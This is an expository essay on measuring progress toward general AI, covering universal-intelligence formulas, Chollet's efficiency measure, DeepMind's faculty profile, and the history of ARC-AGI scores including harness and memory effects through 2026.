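The grab-bag fails because its builders must choose the programs before they know the tasks. Suppose a bag holds programs for 50 kinds of task, and the testers draw 20 kinds at random from 10,000. About nine times out of ten, the bag will contain no program for any of the 20, so even a general system that learns each task slowly and badly would beat it.

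The tasks must also be kept secret from the developers, because a developer can write the solution to a task into a program that has never been given that task. Chollet therefore requires that the tasks be new to both the program and its developers, and adds that a benchmark should avoid tasks for which people can generate unlimited practice data. Language models can also be exposed to a test by accident, since a published test may end up in their training text.

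Secrecy also doesn't help much if developers can guess what kinds of task will come up. Herbert Roitblat's *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* describes how someone might defeat ARC-AGI, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Developers could generate a huge number of grids, pay people to label the rules those grids might illustrate, and train a model on the labels. Few of the rules in the test would then be new to the model, even if the puzzles were, and the people who wrote the labels would have done most of the reasoning. Roitblat doesn't report that anyone has done this, but the possibility makes a high score harder to interpret.

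A commenter on the 2011 essay doubted that any problem is completely new, because one can always describe a problem abstractly enough to fit a known category. If so, novelty is a matter of degree, and a test of unseen tasks needs a way to measure how much those tasks differ from what the system and its makers had already seen.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the idea of a battery to its limit by including every task that a computer could present. They defined the intelligence of a system as

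*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is universal intelligence.
- *π* is the agent, which is the system under test.
- *μ* is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a game does.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
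- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They consider following this principle intelligent, so they want agents that follow it to do well on average.

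Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe and so adds almost nothing to the sum. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another at random. The learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess but has higher universal intelligence, because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. Adding more complicated skills would raise Deep Blue's score very little. Perfect performance in 1,000 environments that each take 100 bits to describe would add less than 10⁻²⁷.

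Nobody can calculate the sum. It has infinitely many terms, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that even a single environment's complexity is impossible to compute in general. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would need to know what every shorter program does, including those that seem to run forever, but computer scientists have proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

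*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes software of the kind Tyler had in mind, which estimates the sum by sampling. It writes random programs in a language with only a few symbols and uses each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments count for more. The software discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. It runs each of the others twice, the second time with rewards and penalties reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages about zero. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

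This gives testers an unlimited supply of tasks that nobody has seen. But Legg and Veness note that, with such a simple language, the tasks emphasise small mathematical and logical problems like those in some IQ tests. A reference computer that resembled the real world would produce more relevant tasks, but it would be much harder to build.

The choice of reference computer raises Goertzel's weighting problem again. A computer whose basic operations work on lists needs only short programs to describe environments made of lists, so those environments count for more. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much this can matter. They imagined an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets the maximum reward forever or none, and chose a reference computer that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent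 that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, no matter what else either can do.

With a suitable reference computer, any program can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even one that does nothing. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own reference computer but can score close to the minimum under others. Leike and Hutter call such reference computers unnatural but report that attempts to define a natural one have failed.

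Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple reference computer to another would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. But Legg and Veness say the choice is important for more limited agents, so it remains a concern for anyone testing an unfinished system.

The emphasis on simplicity can also be disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those below 100 bits. A system that improved greatly, but only at complicated work such as scientific research, would score hardly any higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

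### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills also has a formal version, in which each task contributes roughly

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, multiplies each task by the value that the tester places on it, and allows for different possible courses of training. Chollet expresses the other quantities as shares of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough:

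- **Prior knowledge** is the share that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training supplies and that is new to the system.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share still missing from the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is high when the test differs a lot from the training.

Prior knowledge and experience are in the denominator because both give the system part of the answer. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on tasks of the same generalisation difficulty. One started with 60% of the necessary information and received another 40% in training, for a total of 100%. The other started with 10% and received 30%, for a total of 40%. The second system scores two and a half times as high.

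A grab-bag of programs scores zero on a task that one of its programs already performs. The initial system contains the whole solution, so the generalisation difficulty is zero, and because skill is multiplied by that difficulty, the score is zero even if the skill is perfect. A partially general system that learns the task poorly still scores above zero.

Chollet's measure counts only relevant knowledge, so it barely penalizes a language model for having read poetry when the test is in physics. But nobody knows how much of a model's training text is relevant to a particular physics problem. The exact measure is also impossible to compute, because it relies on the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar prior knowledge, setting a skill level they can all reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it.

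The weighting problem remains, since the tester still decides which tasks matter and how much, but Chollet makes that choice explicit. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to place all possible intelligence on one absolute scale, and argues that people can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans.

### A profile of ten faculties

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoids an overall score. It measures systems against human performance, although Legg, who co-wrote it, had wanted a measure free of human bias in 2007. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to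 use several basic faculties together.

Testers would give the system many tasks for each faculty, in various formats, some easy for people and some hard. The tasks would ideally be private, and an independent party would check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The profile would then show, for each faculty, the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

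Consider a household robot that competes each year against a machine built only to make coffee. The numbers below are invented.

| Test | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coffee-making contest | Lost | Lost |
| Perception, people outperformed | 55% | 60% |
| Memory, people outperformed | 5% | 45% |
| Executive functions, people outperformed | 2% | 2% |

The profile shows a large gain in memory, whereas the contest alone would suggest that the robot had not improved. The profile also points to planning as a likely reason for the second defeat. It could also give evidence about cognitive synergy. If the robot did well on all eight basic faculties but badly at problem solving, its parts would seem to work separately but not together.

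Scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms can hide early progress. Suppose the weakest person in the sample gets 30% of the memory tasks right, and the robot improves from 2% to 25%. The robot still outperforms nobody, so its profile doesn't change. If synergy made all of a system's early scores this low, the profile would miss the kind of progress it is meant to show. Testers can avoid this by publishing the raw scores as well.

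Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that much of the framework still needs good tests, especially for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. They also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because tests of the model alone would not show how the product performs. This makes some results hard to interpret, because if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search. Somebody also still has to decide how to weight the different tasks within each faculty, which is the same weighting problem on a smaller scale.

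### Whether there is a line to be partway along

All these measures could improve and still mislead if there is no gradual route to general intelligence. Roitblat compares the search for AGI to the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are cut off. Someone can place 30 dominoes and seem nearly finished, but no arrangement covers the whole board. Each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners were the same colour, so the board has more squares of one colour than the other. Counting dominoes doesn't measure progress toward that insight. The discoveries Roitblat thinks AGI still needs may likewise have no stage at which they partly work.

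The analogy supports caution about any estimate of how far away general AI is. It is less convincing as an argument that nothing can improve gradually, because general intelligence involves many abilities, and language models have already gained some of them gradually.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object more fundamentally that no way of sorting and weighting tasks is uniquely correct. They understand general intelligence as the capacity to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and there are vastly many possible goals and environments. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give a very different number. They argue that intelligence has "no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark", contrary to the usual picture of AI progress, which they compare to climbing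 a mountain where every climber must pass the three-quarter mark on the way up.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond any human's with mistakes that few people would make. They expect this to continue, since AI systems work so differently from brains. People also look uneven when judged by unfamiliar standards, such as a dolphin's, because they can't communicate by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

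This supports Goertzel and Wigmore's warning about single contests without relying on cognitive synergy. But it also undermines their talk of "2/3 of an AGI system" and the question of whether a project is 25% or 75% of the way there, because those fractions have no definite meaning if intelligence has no single scale.

One profile can be better than another even if profiles can't all be ranked on a single scale. The household robot got better at perception and memory and no worse at planning, so its second profile is better than its first under any weighting that gives perception or memory some value. The verdict depends on the weights only when some scores rise and others fall. Measuring the ten human faculties makes sense for someone trying to build *human-level* AGI, because human abilities are the stated target, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that the choice of faculties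 is arbitrary.

The profile doesn't measure how hard the remaining gaps are to close. The robot's 2% for executive functions would be the same whether better planning needed a month of engineering or a discovery that nobody has made.

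## ARC-AGI: specialised solvers against general models, 2020 to 2026

If Goertzel was right about secret tasks, a general system's scores on them should stay near zero for years, even while its builders make progress, and then jump when the system is nearly complete.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark is the longest-running test of whether narrow performance is a misleading gauge of general progress. Its tasks are new to the solver, and both specialised programs and general models have attempted it since 2020. On the newest version, the leading general models scored below 1% in March 2026, and one of them scored 99.9% in September. This looks like the predicted jump, but the scoring rule, the training data or the harness could also explain it.

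### The three versions

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) typically shows two to six example pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one example from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the rule moves objects as if gravity were pulling them. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each task has its own rule and only a few examples, so a solver can't learn the rule from thousands of similar cases.

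ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. Some tasks apply several rules in sequence, and others use shapes as symbols. For example, a legend might show a shape with one hole in red and a shape with two holes in blue, and the solver would have to colour other shapes by counting their holes. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the latest version.

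ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. In one game, cd82, the player uses one key to rotate a bucket and another to dip it in paint, and has to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people completed.

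The designers also tried to measure novelty. They asked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers made them unlike the public ones so that studying the public games would teach developers little about the rest.

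### Solvers built for coloured grids

The first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning entry solved about 20% of the secret tasks with program search. Its developer had written a library of basic grid operations, and the program tried combinations of them until it found some that turned every example input into the right output. This works well for short rules, but the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs and ten billion five-step ones.

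Among general models, GPT-3 solved none of the tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. That year's best competition entry, a specialised solver, reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further on each task's examples. General models overtook the specialised solvers in December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had included the public training tasks in its training data. The technical report attributes the change to models that reason at length before they answer.

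Small specialised solvers could still beat many general models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises a draft of its answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all far larger. But xAI's general model Grok 4 had already scored higher on both versions.

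In November 2025 NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with a score of 24%. Versions of GPT-5 had scored 10% to 18%. NVARC generated large numbers of practice puzzles and used test-time training on a model with 4 billion parameters. It also worked under tight limits, at a cost that ARC Prize reported as about $0.20 per task.

An even simpler program also did fairly well. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a 2026 solver that has no neural network and searches for short programs to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. Combined with NVARC's solver, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two methods apparently solved somewhat different puzzles.

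### A drop from 76% to 17%

In September 2026 Cognizant, a technology company, reported on a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Almost every design choice exploited the format:

- The model's vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four to mark rows, grids and the ends of a sequence.
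- Each symbol carries coordinates, so the model can tell which cells are neighbours.
- The training data includes recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of the grids.
- The model learned to predict four symbols ahead instead of one, which raised its score from about 70% to 76%.
- Simple checks discard answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the two grids.

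The training data also included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not the answers the model had to produce.

The same approach scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, even though the format was identical. Part of the drop is because ARC-AGI-2 is harder. ARC Prize's *Results* lists general models that scored similarly on ARC-AGI-1 and also did much worse on ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
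|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cognizant's small model | Specialised | 76% | 17% | 22% |
| Reflection's Beam 1.0 | General | 74% | 23.5% | 32% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling | General | 79.5% | 36.5% | 46% |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | General | 53.5% | 10.3% | 19% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | General | 98.5% | 89.2% | 91% |

The specialised model lost a larger share of its score than the two general models that matched it on ARC-AGI-1. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker general model, lost an even larger share, so a steep drop is not a reliable sign of a narrow system. The comparison is also rough because Cognizant tested on the public tasks, while ARC Prize tests models on private ones.

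The drop does show that a high score on one version is a poor predictor of the score on the next. Cognizant's model matched general models with billions of parameters on ARC-AGI-1, and someone who saw only that result might have concluded that it reasoned as well as those models. Cognizant doesn't claim this, and says that specialised models can't replace large general ones across every task.

Specialised solvers later came close to the best general model on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the competition whose results came out on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Another entrant reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard with a model of only 76 million parameters. The best general model, GPT-6.2, scored 95.8%.

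### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

A player of ARC-AGI-3 gets credit for finishing a level in few actions. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. The score for a level is

*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the number taken by a typical person among those who completed the level on a first attempt. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. The upper limit of 1.15 limits how much a single lucky shortcut can raise the average.

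Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. Suppose a model finishes the first two levels with twice the person's actions, scoring 25% on each, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 + 2) × 25% ÷ 15, or 5%, although it completed 40% of the levels. To save money, testers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so in official tests a model that would have finished a level very slowly usually fails it.

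This score measures one part of Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs in a new game. It leaves out what the system knew beforehand and how much computation it used. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 once. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

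Specialised systems led at first. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a contest on three unpublished games from a preview of ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, as the winner with 12.58% and 18 completed levels. It was a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change something on the screen and tried those. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%.

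Leading general models did much worse when the full benchmark came out in March 2026. The best of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the technical report. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different scores and describes a slightly different scoring rule, but it also puts every model below 1%. This resembles the situation in the 2011 essay, where a simple program does better than an unfinished general system. The comparison isn't direct, however, because the preview had only three games, and for the full benchmark the designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels.

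| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | 12.58% | Three preview games |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard harness |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard harness |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard harness |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
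| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's memory features |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard harness |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | Competition entry |

Scores improved slightly again between spring and July, with Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* giving 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He noted in July that the benchmark would be solved by the end of the year if the trend continued, but progress turned out to be faster than that.

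A model can score zero on an ARC-AGI-3 game even after working out some of its controls. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of play and reasoning from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by the fourth action that one key rotated the bucket, and by the sixth that another applied paint. It scored zero because it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the bucket and then dip it.

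ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 generated more ideas than Opus 4.7 but was worse at settling on one. In one game, it identified that objects moved as mirror images but kept returning to other theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Both models had some of the abilities they needed for these games but could not yet use them together, which is close to what Goertzel and Wigmore described. An outsider who saw only the scores would have concluded that neither model could do anything useful in the games. But Goertzel and Wigmore were warning about scores, and the replays let testers see partial progress without trusting the developers' theory of intelligence.

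Success on one level could also mislead. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did but still finished the first level in 37 actions, because the level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. On the second level it kept acting on the same mistake and never recovered.

By September, however, GPT-6 Astra with its memory features on used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote itself compact notes in a notation it had made up, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

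### Taking away a model's memory

The gap between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, so comparing the two scores is the closest these results come to testing a general system with one part removed.

OpenAI had examined the same issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

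OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and compaction summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Both of those scores are for the 25 public games. The official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% are for the harder private games, so the 38.3% does not mean that the settings raised the official score or that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, because the scoring compares performance on each level with that of a person who did fairly well on it.

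ARC Prize later tested Astra on the private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The provider adapter kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction. Testers also varied how much the model reasoned before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
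| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At low effort, Astra lost more than four-fifths of its score when most of its memory was removed, close to the steep fall that Goertzel and Wigmore predicted for a system with missing parts. At maximum effort, it kept almost two-thirds of its score, apparently because it could work out again the information it had lost. Extra reasoning made hardly any difference when the memory was intact.

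Without the adapter, other models' scores fell by amounts in the same range. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 100% to 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 97.5% to 49.8%. These losses are larger than those in most of the studies that removed parts from agents.

The comparison is an imperfect test of the synergy premise for three reasons. The standard harness removed only some of the memory, since a model could still write notes. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in unfamiliar conditions, and the score of a model trained to rely on notes might fall less. Nobody has published separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so the published results don't show whether each helps more when the other is on.

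Memory was not enough for a high score without a capable model. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same features as Astra but scored 38.3% on easier games. Astra scored at least 96.7% on harder games at every level of effort.

### A harness that worked on one game and not another

A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its record of past actions by writing short Python programs. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

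The technical report treats this as evidence that a harness designed for certain games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder describes TR87 as the known game. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the report lists as the ones the researchers built their harnesses for, so the two results can't show that familiarity made the difference. Opus 4.6 may have lacked only good access to its own history in TR87, but lacked something else as well in BP35.

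Either way, someone who saw only the TR87 result would have greatly overestimated the model. The model and harness together achieved that score on one game, and a general system should not need people to design a new harness for each kind of task.

ARC Prize's rules are meant to separate help of this kind from ordinary memory features. After OpenAI published its July result, Chollet said a harness was off limits if someone had built it for the benchmark or included knowledge of the format. He accepted general settings any customer could use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the standard harness and the provider adapter.

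### Specialised entries built on general models

The best competition entries of 2026 were only partly specialised. All three winners of ARC Prize's midyear prize for the leading open entries on ARC-AGI-3 used general open models, according to ARC Prize. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with a small network trained from scratch, switched to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters. The other two winners used Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion.

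The teams added surprisingly little to their models. Tufa Labs gave its model a way to write and run Python, several views of the game, and a rule for dropping old messages. It found that hand-designed tools made the model worse, and that its gains came from better base models and the use of images. The third-placed entrant had written software to generate several possible moves and choose among them, but its best run used none of it.

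In December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. A press release from the runner-up, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts Chen's entry 1.40 points behind the winner and the third-placed NVIDIA team 11.86 points behind Chen. Entries had to run offline, so teams could not use the largest commercial models.

Tufa Labs' score is higher than Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness and much lower than Astra's 99.9% with the adapter. Neither comparison is fair, because the competition uses a different set of private games and lets entrants add whatever they think will help. Most of the ability came from a general model, which the team fitted to the games, so the result shouldn't be counted as a win for narrow AI over general AI.

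This history is evidence against the simpler-rival premise. In 2025 the best approach to ARC-AGI-3 was a small network with no general knowledge. A year later, the same team did much better by starting with a general model and adding little to it.

### What produced the jump

Squared scoring makes any improvement look more sudden. If every model had finished every level and they differed only in how many actions they took, GPT-5.5's 0.43% would mean that it took about 15 times as many actions as a person. The later scores of 7.78%, 30.16% and 62.7% would correspond to 3.6, 1.8 and 1.3 times as many. On that assumption, models steadily needed fewer actions, and the jump in scores came from the squaring.

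Testers stop a model at five times the human number of actions, which rules out an average of 15 times the human number, so the low scores must come mainly from levels that models never finished. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. It had expected AI systems to solve games slowly before they solved them efficiently. When Opus 5 scored 30.2%, it solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The score had risen mostly because the model could now play some games well, not because it played all of them a little faster.

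The most dramatic rise, from 7.78% in July to 99.9% in September, came partly from a better model and partly from a change to a harness with better memory. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 7.78%, 30.16%, 62.7% and then 81.2% in November. This is still extremely fast, but the intermediate scores were visible, and someone following them in July would have known that something was changing.

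Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of game. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with the earlier versions, intentionally or not. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. The model then needs to adapt much less on the real test.

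Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder compares its score with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the developer Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

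Training for the format probably explains only part of the rise, since later models scored almost 100% on the private games, which differ from the public ones by design. Having the format available was also not enough for a high score. In October 2026 Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored only 2.82%, though it came out months after Opus 5. A Witness result for Astra would help settle how much of its ability carries over to other games.

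The jump is also visible across models of different ability. ARC Prize's results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models or families of models tested from July to November 2026. Six scored above 96%, three scored between 30% and 73%, and ten scored about 10% or less. The lowest group includes all nine that scored below 83% on ARC-AGI-2. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

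This is roughly the pattern Goertzel expected. Models with considerable ability on simpler puzzles scored almost nothing on the games, while slightly more able models scored far higher. The provider adapter exaggerates the gap, though, because several of the highest scores depend on it. Without it, Gemini 4 Argon would be in the middle group.

### A step change without a complete system

Goertzel expected the jump to come when a system was nearly complete, and this part of his prediction has held up poorly. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra also lacks lasting memory of its own, and the adapter preserves only what Astra has learned in the current game.

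Someone could defend the prediction by saying that Astra has all the parts these games require, even if it lacks others needed for full generality. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, because a jump would then show that a system had become complete enough for one family of tasks, and people would have to expect a separate jump for each family.

The three versions of ARC-AGI fit that weaker claim better. General models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025 and on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026, and each time they rose to near the maximum within about two years. Models that had done well on ARC-AGI-2 started close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. If there were a single critical level of completeness, scores would have jumped once, and models should then have had little trouble with new, unfamiliar tasks.

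Scores on each version start low partly because ARC Prize designs it to measure what people can do and current AI cannot. It replaces a version once models have mastered it. Any benchmark built this way will begin with scores near zero, whether or not intelligence depends on many parts working together. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If it chooses those tasks as before, the best models of 2026 will probably do badly on them too.

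## Can the argument excuse any lack of results?

If an incomplete general system is bound to look poor, its builders can always explain poor results by saying it is unfinished. Goertzel and Wigmore wrote that a lack of impressive intermediate results "may not imply one is on a wrong development path".

Suppose a team has worked for ten years on a general architecture that still does nothing well. The team can say that two parts are missing, and five years later that one part is missing, or that all the parts are there but need tuning because general intelligence depends sensitively on details. If poor results don't count against a design until it is complete, and only the builders can say when that is, no result ever has to count against it. A team with a hopeless architecture could give the same explanation for the same lack of results as a team with a sound one, so a funder who accepts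 the explanation from one team has no reason to reject it from another.

Critics charged early on that the argument could excuse any lack of results. On an AGI mailing list in June 2012, one compared AGI developers to Don Quixote and said a proper technological field should insist on empirical testing.

Goertzel and Wigmore expected the suspicion. They wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test of intermediate progress, because it would help them persuade sceptics, funders and possible collaborators, and that they would celebrate if anyone found a compelling one. Goertzel's other work supports this, since he helped write the roadmap in which Adams and colleagues proposed seven scenarios as milestones. But the objection stands even if they are sincere, because an honest team can be wrong about its design, and the argument would keep both the team and its funders from noticing the mistake.

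The objection is too strong if it means that nothing could refute the argument itself. Evidence bears on its premises, which concern how badly systems perform with parts missing and whether simpler programs beat them. The claim that one particular unfinished system is on the right path is much harder to refute. Goertzel expected a nearly complete system's scores to jump at some point, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment". Unless the builders can say beforehand where that point lies, no number of poor scores can refute their claim.

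### How much a lack of results counts

A lack of results can still be evidence against a project, even if it is weak. Its strength depends on how often unsound projects would have nothing to show, compared with sound ones.

Imagine 1,000 projects, 300 of which have a sound approach. Suppose the 2011 argument is right and 90% of the sound projects have no impressive results yet. Suppose also that 98% of the unsound projects have none, and that the other 2% have impressed people by luck or by gaming a test. That leaves 270 sound projects and 686 unsound ones without impressive results. The chance that a project without impressive results is sound is therefore 270/956, or about 28%, compared with 30% for a project picked at random from all 1,000.

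If the argument is wrong and half of the sound projects would have shown results by this stage, then 150 sound projects and 686 unsound ones have no results. The chance that a project without results is sound falls to about 18%.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

*P*(sound, given no results) = *p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

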